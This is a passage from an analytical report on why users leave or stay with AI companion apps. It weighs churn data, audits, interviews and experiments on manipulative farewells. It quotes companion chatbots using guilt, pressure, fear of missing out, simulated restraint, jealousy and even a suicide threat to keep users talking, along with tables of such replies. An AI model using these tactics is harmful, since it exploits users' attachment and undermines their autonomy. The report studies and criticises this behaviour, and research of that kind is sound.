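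It is reasonable to measure how well an app keeps its committed customers. But this measure also makes young AI companies look more valuable, and both authors are partners at a16z, which invests in such companies. Their data come from dozens of top performers, so failed products are mostly missing. The data also track revenue, which can hide departures. If only 30 of the 40 subscribers were left in month 12, but each paid 20% more, the score would still be 90%.

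ChatGPT's curve even turns upwards after a while, as people who had left or cut back return. Rodriguez and Immerman attribute this to product improvements. High churn at individual products has not stopped the market from growing. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that total time in generative AI apps would more than double in a year, from 17.2 billion hours in the first half of 2025.

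### Companion apps: heavy use and poor records

Companion apps matter most to the argument about attachment, but there seems to be no public dataset that follows new users across a range of them for even a month. The widely quoted market figures measure downloads and revenue rather than how long users stay. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025) reproduces estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures of 220 million total downloads by July 2025. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) adds that revenue came to $1.18 per download and that the top tenth of apps earned 89% of that revenue. Revenue per download would be low if most people left quickly, or if millions used the apps every day without paying.

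The most specific claim about day-30 retention appears in Kapex's *Retention Benchmarks for AI Companion Apps* (2026), which says that companion apps keep 5–15% of users at day 30. It credits the range to analyses of data from Sensor Tower, data.ai and other analytics firms but names no dataset, sample or date. The range may be about right, but it can't be traced, so it isn't evidence. The article also says that the average app loses 70–90% of users by then, which would leave 10–30% rather than 5–15%. Kapex sells memory software for AI products and blames the losses on poor memory.

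Harper Zhu co-founded the studio behind Bside, a game in which players design an AI character and look after it. In *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed*, Zhu (2026) reports that about 60% of new players return the next day and about 25% are active a week after installing, compared with the mobile averages she cites of 26% and 11–13%. She gives no day-30 figure. The studio has an incentive to publish good numbers, and a product that appeals only through novelty would also have a strong first week.

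Zhu's more surprising finding is that 41% of Bside's active players in July 2026 never opened the chat. Players were 5.4 percentage points more likely to return a week after a day when they played an adventure with their character than a week after a day when they chatted. Zhu calls chat the part of the product most exposed to novelty decay, though she notes that the comparison is only a correlation and that adventures attract the keenest players. A small group who only chatted had unusually high retention. She attributes the benefit of designing a character to players' reluctance to lose it, which she calls "a loss-aversion with a face". Her account gives some support to the idea that a sense of ownership keeps people using a product after the novelty of conversation fades, but it doesn't test that idea.

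The best-documented case is Ebb, a chatbot in the meditation app Headspace that offers emotional support and recommends exercises. *Real-World Use of a Mental Health AI Companion* (Callahan, Tanner and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 393,969 users. Between late July and the start of October 2025, 153,249 people tried Ebb's second version and had an average of 2.9 sessions each.

That average combines two very different groups. About a third of the users returned on another day within the same week at least once, and they accounted for three-quarters of all sessions. The other 99,515 people had 109,926 sessions, barely more than one each. The most active user had 1,107 sessions in ten weeks.

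The study comes from Headspace's own staff, and it gives two conflicting figures for the share of second-version users who had two sessions within a week, 50.8% and 35.1%. The higher figure can't be right if the session totals are, because the people outside the returning third had too few sessions between them for more than 42% of all users to have had two.

Callahan and colleagues suggest that fuller memory, among other improvements, helped the second version of Headspace's Ebb keep more people than the first. But Headspace changed the memory, conversation style, recommendations and safety system together, while also opening Ebb to more members. It observed the first version for almost ten months and the second for ten weeks. These differences make it impossible to tell how much memory contributed, if at all. Ebb is also a poor stand-in for Replika, because Ebb's users mostly described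 it as a guide or a place to reflect, and some wanted clear reminders that it was an AI.

People who stay with companion apps can use them heavily. Apptopia estimated in July 2025 that Character.AI's users spent almost two and a half hours a day in the app. A year earlier, Axios' *The AI boyfriend business is booming* reported a16z data in which companion apps had more than ten times as many monthly sessions per user as general assistants. Averages like these describe people who are still active. If an app lost 95 of its first 100 users and the remaining five talked to it for two hours a day, it could truthfully report that average.

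Use also varies widely between kinds of companion. In *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) examined 110 platforms, mostly through web traffic from January to March 2025. Visitors to sites that mixed friendship, romance and other uses came 16 times a month on average, while visitors to purely romantic or sexual sites came about three times. These figures measure how often people visit, not how long they keep using a site, so they don't establish the low retention that Qian and colleagues attribute to the romantic sites. Someone who visits three times a month might keep doing so for two years. The data also largely miss phone apps, and the mixed group includes Snapchat, which people open often for reasons unrelated to its chatbot.

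If a companion app has few heavy users and the rest leave early, its income depends on a small group. The company would then have more reason to keep its keenest users, who are also the most likely to be attached, than to win back bored ones. However, this concentration of use is well documented only for Ebb, which Headspace sells as part of a larger subscription.

### Do people leave because the novelty has gone?

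These datasets record that users stopped paying or didn't open an app. Either can have several causes, so none of the datasets measures novelty decay.

Many AI apps help with a task that eventually ends. RevenueCat gives the example of a subscriber who wants one professional headshot made from a selfie. Once she gets it and shares it, she has no reason to return, though she may have been very happy with the app. A retention curve can also suggest fading interest when it combines users with lasting and temporary needs. Suppose 100 people subscribe, 30 with a lasting use for the app and 70 with a single task. If half of those still working on their task finish it and leave each month, about 39 subscribers remain after three months and 31 after six. The curve falls steeply and then flattens, as Rodriguez and Immerman describe, without anyone losing interest.

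The share of subscribers who return after cancelling can partly show whether people left because they had finished a task or because the novelty had faded, since a task can come up again but novelty usually doesn't return. Across all the apps in its main report, RevenueCat found that 20% of people who cancelled a monthly plan resubscribed within a year. The figure was 36% for productivity apps, 41% of which are AI apps, and between 6% and 8% for games. The productivity figure fits recurring needs much better than boredom, though better AI models could also have drawn people back. There is no comparable figure for companion apps, where it would be especially useful.

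When Google Play asks people why they are cancelling, between 25% and 45% give a reason related to cost, depending on the type of app, and between 26% and 40% say they didn't use the app enough. Technical problems account for 3–7% in most categories. Finding a better app is a less common reason, so switching to a rival is probably not the main cause, at least among apps in general. But these answers can't show whether novelty matters, because the survey didn't offer loss of novelty as a reason. The subscriber in the earlier example, who cancelled when a $10 app had become worth only $8.50 to her, could truthfully have chosen "cost" or "not enough usage".

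Some users cancel too early for novelty to have worn off. Of the people who cancel a three-day trial, 55% do so on the first day. Some of them must have disliked what they saw, and others probably cancelled early so they wouldn't forget. Failed payments, rather than a decision to leave, cause 32% of cancellations on Google Play and 15% on Apple's App Store.

Subscription records can also miss novelty decay. RevenueCat found that only 39% of monthly renewals came from people who had opened the app in roughly the 15 days before the charge. The other 61% came from people who had apparently stopped using the app, at least for the moment, but whom RevenueCat still counts as retained. Their continued payments fit the payment card evidence on inertia.

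Separating these causes would take repeated ratings from the same people or the staggered test that Sadeghi and colleagues describe. A company could do either with its existing users. Retention figures support the claim that AI apps lose most of their subscribers, but alone they don't show how much of that loss is due to boredom.

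## What audits and user diaries find in companion apps

Subscription records show a company when a user left, but not whether anything their AI companion said made leaving harder. Researchers have studied this by following a script in the apps and recording what happens, and by asking long-term users to share their chats. Both methods have found guilt cues and memory hooks in popular companion apps. It is less clear how many were deliberate.

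A companion app can plead with a departing user only if the user says goodbye, and many people just close the app. To measure how often users say goodbye, De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl". The phrases appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. They also appeared in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from the team's earlier experiment, in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day. The combined rate is about one conversation in eight. The paper's discussion section gives the rate as "nearly a quarter", which fits only the Cleverbot data.

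Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. This is partly because the search counted a parting phrase anywhere in the conversation, and longer conversations have more room for one. The three datasets also exclude the big commercial apps. If the pattern holds there too, a company that wanted to intervene when users say goodbye would most often reach people who had been talking for a long time.

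### How six apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues then tested six widely used apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, starting a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that the app couldn't draw on earlier chats. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones by which of six tactics they used.

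| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Makes the user feel she is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that her leaving hurts the AI | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Pressure to respond | Presses her with questions | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something she would miss | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 58 |
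| Restraint | Acts as if she can't go without permission | The character grabs her arm: "No, you're not going." | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if she hadn't sent it | The character returns to the previous topic | 12 |

Some of the 374 manipulative replies used more than one tactic, so the tactic counts, calculated from the published percentages, add up to 401. The apps differed widely.

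| App | What it offers | Adverts | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Many characters | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Many characters | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | One companion | No | 31% |
| Character.AI | Many characters | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Many characters | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | One wellness companion | No | 0% |

The average usually quoted from this audit, 37.4%, excludes Flourish. It represents 374 of 1,000 replies from the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. De Freitas and colleagues gave 43% in the abstract of an earlier version, which matches neither calculation. They corrected the abstract to 37% in the October 2025 version but left "nearly half" in the discussion, and they wrote "over one-third" in their summary for an April 2026 webinar. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the figure was much larger than anyone on the team had expected.

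How alarming the results are depends on which replies count as manipulative. The most common tactic is a line like "You're leaving already?", which a friend might also say at a party. Without it, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative. Emotional neglect, the clearest guilt cue of the six tactics, appeared in about 8% of replies. Descriptions of physically restraining the user, such as grabbing their arm, appeared in 5%, which is high after only four messages.

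The conversations were too short for a bond to form, so the tactics don't depend on a long relationship. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the tactics are part of the apps' default behavior. If the clinginess were deliberately engineered, we would expect it to increase when the user tries to leave. But the audit recorded only the reply to the goodbye. Without a sample from the middle of the chat, we can't tell whether the clinginess increased, because a character who is needy from the first message will also be needy at the end.

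The rates also don't closely match how the companies earn money. Of the three apps with adverts, which gain most directly from longer chats, two had the highest rates and the third had the lowest of any app except Flourish. Six apps are too few to show whether the source of income affects the rates, and these apps also differ in their characters and underlying models. The audit can't show whether clingy goodbyes keep people subscribed, because its scripted users had no subscriptions to cancel. Testing that would require experiments with people.

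### Daily rewards, levels and diaries

Rauh and colleagues also examined the parts of the apps outside the conversation. In November 2025 they listed more than 130 companion apps. They chose Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, which had the most users among the apps that focus on simulating relationships and let people customise the character. A researcher opened an account on each, created a character where the app allowed it and tried the free features, then bought a subscription, explored what it unlocked and cancelled it. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and then for 25, to see how it would try to bring a user back. For most of the process, two people annotated the recordings independently and then compared their annotations.

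Annotators recorded 276 dark patterns. In 87 cases the app hid, delayed or distorted information, often about prices. In another 100 it skewed the user's choices, more than half the time through lopsided presentation, such as a prominent button for the option the company preferred. The remaining 89 fitted neither group. They also noted 171 instances of anthropomorphic design, in which the app presented a character as having feelings, a body or a past.

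These totals are a poor guide to which app is worst, because annotators have more to mark in an app with more screens. Many of the patterns could also appear in a shopping app and have nothing to do with attachment. The annotators disagreed about 12% of the 89 miscellaneous cases, twice the average rate, often over whether a common sales technique had become manipulative.

Some features, however, give users a direct reason to come back. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts this reward on the subscription page, so users see the subscription offer whenever they collect it. All three apps also have levels that track the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". A user who quits at a high level loses her progress along with her companion, which makes it harder to leave.

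Linky and Paradot also give users in-app currency for turning on notifications. Linky then sends dozens a day, most of them suggestive, and a user who wants them to stop has to find at least four settings on two screens. Apps without daily rewards still encourage regular visits, for instance through characters that express worry about the user's absence. When a user closes a chat in HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters to talk to, which is a simpler method that doesn't rely on affection for any one character.

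Companion apps use memory both as a feature and as something to sell. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, and some entries seem meant to get the user to discuss a particular subject or reveal more about themselves. The diary gives the user something new to read on each visit, which may partly offset fading novelty. Paradot announces new memories, then asks the user to upgrade before showing them. Some apps also exaggerate how much their characters can remember, with claims such as "infinite" memory.

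The clearest example of an app using memories to keep users comes from Character.AI. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about compulsive chatbot use, quotes the message that appeared in 2025 when a user tried to delete her account. It warned that she would lose her characters and chats, and also "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". Warning people that deletion will erase their data is good practice, but mentioning love turns the warning into an appeal to guilt.

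Rauh and colleagues also told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character pleaded with them to stay, as quoted earlier. Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?", and Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel their chats. HiWaifu's gave a mildly guilt-inducing reply but ended by walking away. Paradot sent a picture of the character with a blank expression. The test used only one message per app, so these replies are examples, not measurements. Many ordinary cancellation forms also ask customers why they are leaving, but here the question comes from a character that has professed closeness since the first conversation.

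To check whether ordinary users notice the same behaviours, Rauh and colleagues searched 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps. The apps differed in the reviews in much the same way as in the audit. However, the researchers read only the 20 reviews that best matched each behaviour on each app, so the reviews support the comparison between apps but can't be used to estimate how many users were bothered. The walk-throughs also covered only a new user's early experience, so researchers have to rely on users' own accounts to learn what happens after months of use.

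### What long-term users describe

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, mostly in response to prompts about particular moments, such as a bedtime conversation. Some relationships had lasted more than a year, compared with the four exchanges in the farewell audit.

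Several companions asked for reassurance. One woman said her companion on the app Maoxiang kept asking whether she really loved him or was only there because he met some need of hers, and that he wouldn't believe her when she swore she did. A man told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what had made it worry. Other users said their companions constantly asked follow-up questions, so conversations never reached a natural end.

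Companions also objected when users spent time with other people or tried to break up with them. A Character.AI user visiting her real boyfriend's city got phone notifications from her companion asking where she was and why she was with someone else. When another Character.AI user tried to end a relationship with a companion who had become controlling, the companion threatened to kill himself if she left. The threat hurt retention, because it left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

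A third woman had planned to delete Replika after an exam, when she would no longer need its support, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". She stopped using it anyway. When she logged in again several years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

The link to revenue was most direct on the app BIMOBIMO, which limits how many free messages a user can send each day. One user said that her AI boyfriend would get angry during arguments and block her, and she would have to win him back. The arguments used up her free messages quickly, "and then you have to pay for more". The company could profit from these arguments without having planned them, because a quarrelsome character makes users reach the message limit sooner.

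Users welcomed some of the same features. The BIMOBIMO user felt that her companion cared when he brought up small details she had mentioned much earlier. A man who used Kindroid tried to leave but went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so alive. He thought the $40 he paid was worth it because talking to a companion who shared his experience of autism helped his mental health. His payments probably reflect a combination of good value, attachment and difficulty leaving.

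Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users". They propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interfaces that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, in ways that serve the product rather than the user. Their evidence for the behaviour is good because it includes the companions' own words, but interviews with users can't establish that the behaviour was designed. The interviewers asked about conflicts and memorable moments, which would bring out dramatic examples, and recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online. The sixteen interviews can therefore show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

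*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on a much larger set of accounts, 3,930 Reddit posts probably written by teenagers. An AI model selected the posts using clues such as mentions of school or parents, and nobody verified the writers' ages. About 15% of the posts were about what the platforms did, including updates, subscriptions, filters and lost data. The search and the selection of quotations favoured posts about dependence and distress, so that figure isn't an estimate for teenagers in general.

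These posts suggest that attachment to a character can become dependence on the company that runs it. One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another thought about spending money they couldn't really afford to see how a new companion would develop. One had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. When an update changed a companion's personality, one user felt that the character had died, and another compared the experience to an unwanted break-up.

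Users also built much of the shared history themselves. They reminded characters of things the characters had forgotten, copied old chats into new accounts and, in one case, built a replacement for the platform rather than wait for it to come back. This effort makes even an unreliable product harder to leave, because users would be abandoning something they had helped to make. But the effort was needed partly because the characters' memory didn't work, and a company carefully cultivating attachment would be unlikely to choose outages and clumsy updates.

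Some of these posts also described guilt. One teenager wrote that their character seemed upset whenever they mentioned going away for a while. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as if that would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real.

### Role-play habits or company decisions

Much of this clinginess could come from fiction. Jealous lovers and tearful partings are common in the novels and fan fiction that language models probably learn from, and a model playing a devoted boyfriend may imitate them without any instruction to keep the user talking. The reply in which a character grabs the user's arm is written as role-play, with the action between asterisks. Another user created the character who threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character in a book that the woman hadn't read.

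General-purpose assistants behaved in similar ways. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had their relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok rather than with a dedicated companion app. One woman's relationship with one of these assistants turned romantic after it ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". These cases fit the by-product explanation but don't rule out commercial motives, since most of these assistants also have paid subscriptions. Some of these users had also set up romantic scenes themselves.

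Users' tastes matter too. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, De Freitas and colleagues picked at random from the popular characters on the screen, and characters become popular because people choose them. Linky has a "Yandere" category, named after a type of character whose love is possessive and sometimes violent. Users who pick a character from that category and are then told they aren't allowed to leave are getting roughly the behavior they chose.

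Other behaviour was so unwelcome that it looks more like a failure to control the characters than a retention strategy. Teenagers complained that characters they had set up as parents turned sexual or carried on after being told to stop. The woman on Maoxiang argued with her companion because he turned every topic to sex, and he told her it was part of his nature.

The results for Replika and Flourish are harder to explain in this way. Replika offers a single companion, and the researchers made a new profile for every conversation, so characters created by other users can't explain its 31%. Training still could, but the company chooses how to train and instruct its companion. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate is very probably below 2%, and a language model can evidently act as a companion without trying to stop users from leaving.

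De Freitas and colleagues had predicted this result, and they take it as support for the view that designing for wellness or for retention influences how a company's app behaves. They may be right, but Flourish differs from the other apps in several ways. It is a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a social purpose as well as to profit. It sold no premium add-ons at the time, and its companion is a "wellness buddy" rather than a lover or an anime character. A wellness coach has little reason to get emotional when a user says goodbye, whoever owns the company, so one app isn't enough to separate the effect of the business model from the effect of the role.

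Flourish's result weakens the excuse that clingy goodbyes are unavoidable. Any of the other companies could run the same test on its own app to see how often the replies are manipulative, then try to reduce them. A company that finds manipulative replies and leaves them in has chosen to keep them, even if they began as an accident.

Interface features are more clearly deliberate, since they don't come from training text. Someone had to decide what earns points toward a relationship level, what each level unlocks, and that Paradot's upgrade page would sit in front of the memories. Of the 171 instances of anthropomorphic design that Rauh and colleagues counted, 67 were in the interface, 84 were in text or images that a model generated, and 20 could have been either, so at least 39% came from parts of the app that people had designed.

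Companion app developers may have copied some deliberate features, such as daily rewards and levels, from mobile games, where they are standard and keep people playing without simulating affection. These features are good evidence that a company wants people to return, but weaker evidence that it set out to make them attached. Replika goes further by placing the user's own companion in the background of its subscription pages. Character.AI's deletion message is the hardest to explain as industry habit, though its writer may have meant it as a joke.

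Some cases combine both causes. A model may have written the jealous wording of the notifications that the Character.AI user received in her boyfriend's city, but someone had to build the system that sent them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative goodbyes come from training, developers' instructions or fine-tuning, and whether the designers know how common these goodbyes are. Comparing an app's replies with those of the same model without the app's instructions would show how much the instructions contribute.

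## Experiments on messages that answer a goodbye

In the farewell audit, a language model played the departing user, so the audit couldn't show whether a clingy reply keeps a person talking. De Freitas and colleagues tested that in three experiments with American adults in May and June 2025. Every kind of manipulative reply they tried in a live chat kept people there longer, by 26 to 82 seconds on average, and the most effective kind didn't appeal to the AI's feelings.

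In the first experiment, the researchers paid 1,161 people $3 each to talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They then used a pop-up to tell participants that the required time was over and ask them to send a goodbye, such as "I'm going to head off now". Jessie gave one of six replies, assigned at random. Five came from the audit and the sixth was neutral. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

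| Reply | What Jessie wrote | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Hint of something unsaid | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
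| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Appeal to neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

The Harvard Gazette reported that engagement after the goodbye rose by as much as 14-fold. That figure applies only to the number of messages people sent after the hint, and the baseline was very low. Every 100 people who got the neutral reply sent 23 further messages, so at least 77 of them sent nothing more. Every 100 people who got the hint sent 360. The difference is 337 messages, which is more than 14 times 23. If everyone who got the neutral reply had sent one message, the same 337 extra messages would have been an increase of about three times.

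How long people stayed also varied widely. After the appeal to neglect, the standard deviation was 91 seconds, more than twice the mean, so most people probably left quickly while a few talked for minutes.

The comparison is also limited because the neutral reply closed the conversation, while the others left the user with something to answer. Someone who reads that Jessie has one more thing to say must send another message to hear it. The experiment had no friendly reply that left the conversation open, such as an offer to pick up the topic tomorrow, so it can't separate the effect of manipulation from the ordinary habit of answering when spoken to.

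People's messages suggest that this habit was strong. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations, 50 for each manipulative reply, in which the person sent at least one more message. About 43% of these people responded politely, and 75.4% restated their wish to leave. One told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too". Another, whose arm the character had just grabbed, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

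In the group that received the hint, by contrast, everyone whose conversation the researchers read showed curiosity, often with a line such as "Sure what is it?" Their messages averaged under five words, about half the length of those in the other groups.

### Curiosity and anger, but little sign of guilt

After the chat, people rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used mediation analysis to test whether a reply raised a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer. If both are true, the feeling may account for part of the reply's effect.

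Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time. This is consistent with people sending a quick retort, such as "Are you threatening me?", and then leaving. Curiosity helped explain the increases in messages, words and time after the hint. After the appeal to neglect, curiosity worked in the opposite direction, perhaps because the neediness put people off. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

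The enjoyment result counts against the idea that people stayed because they like a companion that begs. But the participants were ordinary adults in a paid study, and people who choose a possessive character in an app may feel differently.

The evidence that the replies prolong chats is stronger than the evidence about why they do. The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which people rated only after the conversation had ended. Someone could have become angry during the extra minutes instead of staying because they were angry.

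The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the hint and the neutral reply. Some participants first chatted with Jessie for 5 minutes and others for 15. The hint again prolonged the conversation, and the length of the earlier chat made no detectable difference. The hint also raised curiosity from about 51 points out of 100 to 68 but left expected enjoyment at about 57.

Even so, the rise in curiosity accounted for only 6 or 7 seconds of extra time. If the hint added about 80 seconds, as it did in the first experiment, measured curiosity explains less than a tenth of its effect. Politeness or a wish to finish the exchange may explain some of the rest. The questionnaire may also have measured curiosity badly, since nearly everyone who answered the hint asked what Jessie wanted to say.

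De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the tactics work after five minutes and that "No one should feel like they're immune". The second experiment supports this for the hint, but it doesn't show whether a plea such as "I need you" works better as people get to know a companion. A 15-minute chat is also a poor guide to a relationship that has lasted months.

### What the replies could cost a company

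After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". This led De Freitas and colleagues to ask whether the tactics might drive customers away. In the third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a fictional companion app and read a short exchange in which the user said goodbye. The AI gave one of the same five manipulative replies or a neutral "Okay. That's all for now". People then rated, on 100-point scales, how likely they would be to stop using the app or criticise it to others, and whether the company deserved to be sued.

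| Reply | Intent to leave | Intent to criticise the app | Deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 45.6 | 35.5 | 16.6 |
| Hint of something unsaid | 43.0 | 35.6 | 17.2 |
| Premature exit | 47.9 | 39.2 | 16.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 60.2 | 52.0 | 20.5 |
| Appeal to neglect | 70.0 | 62.1 | 31.0 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 | 37.4 |

Some manipulative farewells prolong use but also raise users' intent to leave. The announcement of a talk by De Freitas (HBS AI Institute, *The Prompt*, 2026) describes this as a trade-off of manipulative farewells, but the most effective tactic, the hint, did not show it. The appeal to neglect kept users 26 seconds longer and raised intent to leave by 24 points. The hint kept them 82 seconds longer, and the small fall in intent to leave could easily be due to chance.

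Given these results, a company that cared only about money would choose the hint. It could also end up using the hint without intending to manipulate anyone, if it tested several replies to a goodbye and kept the one that lengthened sessions without producing complaints. Similarly, De Freitas urged companies in the Harvard Gazette to reconsider the tactics, or to consider "maybe only using some of them rather than others".

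He told Karpas that people are poor at detecting manipulation when a message appeals to their fear of missing out, and that tactics people don't notice may be especially harmful. Participants in the third experiment did notice some manipulation, since they rated all five replies, including the hint, as more manipulative than the neutral one, but they didn't see the hint as a reason to leave. The HBS AI Institute reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. The announcement gives no figures, but the finding suggests that users could learn to resist the hint.

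The audit found fewer hints than appeals to neglect, whereas hints should be common if companion apps had tuned their farewells using experimental results like these. That pattern fits better with the farewells being a by-product of training than a carefully tested way to keep people talking. But companies might get different results from their own users, who may be more attached than people in a short experiment.

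Intent to leave is also only a rough guide to whether people actually leave. The participants had no companion or subscription to give up, and even the neutral reply scored 45.6 on intent to leave. The experiment is better evidence of which replies people dislike than of how many customers a company would lose.

### Does simulated distress make people want to give care?

The lack of a guilt effect fits poorly with a theory that De Freitas has since proposed in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The theory draws on two systems that psychologists use to explain close relationships. The attachment system leads a distressed person to seek comfort, and the caregiving system leads people to comfort someone who seems distressed or vulnerable.

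When an AI companion begs a user to stay, leaving means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning a character that seems to need her. De Freitas calls the second part "caregiving-system capture". A celebrity can't plead with each fan individually, and a pet may need care but can't tell its owner that her feelings make sense.

De Freitas cites the farewell audit and experiments as direct evidence for the theory, but they support it only in part. The appeal to neglect kept people longer than the neutral reply did. But although it was the clearest display of need, it had the weakest effect of the five manipulative replies, and guilt didn't explain that effect.

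De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter in the experiment because, they argue, guilt usually arises between people who are already close, and one short chat does little to create a bond. This is a reasonable reply, but it means the experiment can't count as much support for the theory either.

The guilt scale may also have missed the kind of care that the theory describes. It measured remorse or guilt about trying to leave and the desire to apologise, but a person can comfort someone without feeling any of these. One participant, after repeated pleas, reassured Jessie with "You have been more than enough". But politeness was no more common after the appeal to neglect (54% of those who replied) than after "You're leaving already?" (55%). If distress were especially likely to draw out care, we might expect more politeness after the appeal to neglect.

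Long-term users' accounts fit the theory better. Chen and Hiniker found that participants felt obliged to look after their companions and described the pleas as effective. The woman on Maoxiang suspected her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat. She still thought he might need company more than she did, because he could feel alive only by talking to her.

Researchers could test the theory by strengthening some people's attachment to an AI, for instance through repeated or more personal conversations, and then having the AI show distress when they leave. De Freitas predicts that these people would stay longer than others. He also predicts that feeling responsible for an AI helps explain why some users spend time with it instead of with other people, even after researchers account for the comfort it provides.

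Some indirect evidence supports the idea that farewells matter more in longer relationships. Kirk and colleagues found that people were more likely to say goodbye to an AI after a month of conversations than after a single conversation. They didn't randomly assign people to the longer and shorter studies, though, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Researchers also disagree about how strong these bonds are. De Freitas argues that users show all four markers of attachment, although he regards the evidence for the fourth, a sense of security that helps people get on with life, as the most tentative. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies which found that bonds with robots and chatbots can be meaningful, but that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural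 addiction. If most bonds are weaker than De Freitas believes, users can leave more easily than his theory implies.

### Why extra minutes are not renewals

Each experiment took place in a single session, so none shows whether the reply to a goodbye affects who returns the next day or pays the next month. For most companies, those outcomes matter far more than an extra minute of chat.

The advertising-funded app described earlier makes $1 a month from a user who spends 20 hours there. Suppose she has 40 half-hour chats a month and says goodbye in five of them. If a hint keeps her for 82 extra seconds each time, she stays about seven minutes longer over the month, and the company earns roughly half a cent more.

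At 10% monthly churn, she is worth $10 to the company over her time as a customer, and the extra minutes add about 6 cents. If the hints annoyed enough people to raise churn to 10.1%, the company would lose 10 cents. If they strengthened her habit and cut churn to 9.9%, it would gain another 10 cents. A change in monthly churn of one user in a thousand therefore matters more to the company than all the extra minutes.

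*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did measure whether people kept using a companion, although it didn't compare farewells. One group chatted with a companion every day for 21 days while another played word games. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 22% of the chatbot group had continued their activity since the trial, compared with 62% of the word-game group.

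Real chat logs provide some evidence about longer conversations, but that evidence is correlational. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from participants who included very heavy users. After a message expressing romantic interest, the remaining conversation was more than twice as long on average as after other messages. It was over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These results don't show that the chatbot's words kept people talking. The romantic message could have come from either side, and people who enjoy a romance already have a reason to continue.

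De Freitas and colleagues reproduced the effect of the hint in their second experiment, but there seems to be no independent replication and no published field test in which a companion app randomly assigned farewells and then tracked renewals. The team calls for longer studies in natural settings.

Such a study could also test whether the hint keeps working, since each participant saw it only once. Curiosity depends on not knowing what comes next, so the hint may also lose its effect as its novelty fades. A subscriber who has stayed for "one more thing" ten times, and been shown another selfie each time, may no longer wonder what it is.

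## Month-long trials of enjoyment and attachment

Boredom and attachment take weeks to develop. The best evidence on how they develop together comes from Kirk and colleagues, most of them at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Between April and June 2025, they had 2,028 British adults chat with an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. People who talked to a relationship-seeking AI gradually found it less engaging but grew sadder about losing it. Both changes were small, and the sadness rose mostly in the last week.

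### Setting an AI's warmth by number

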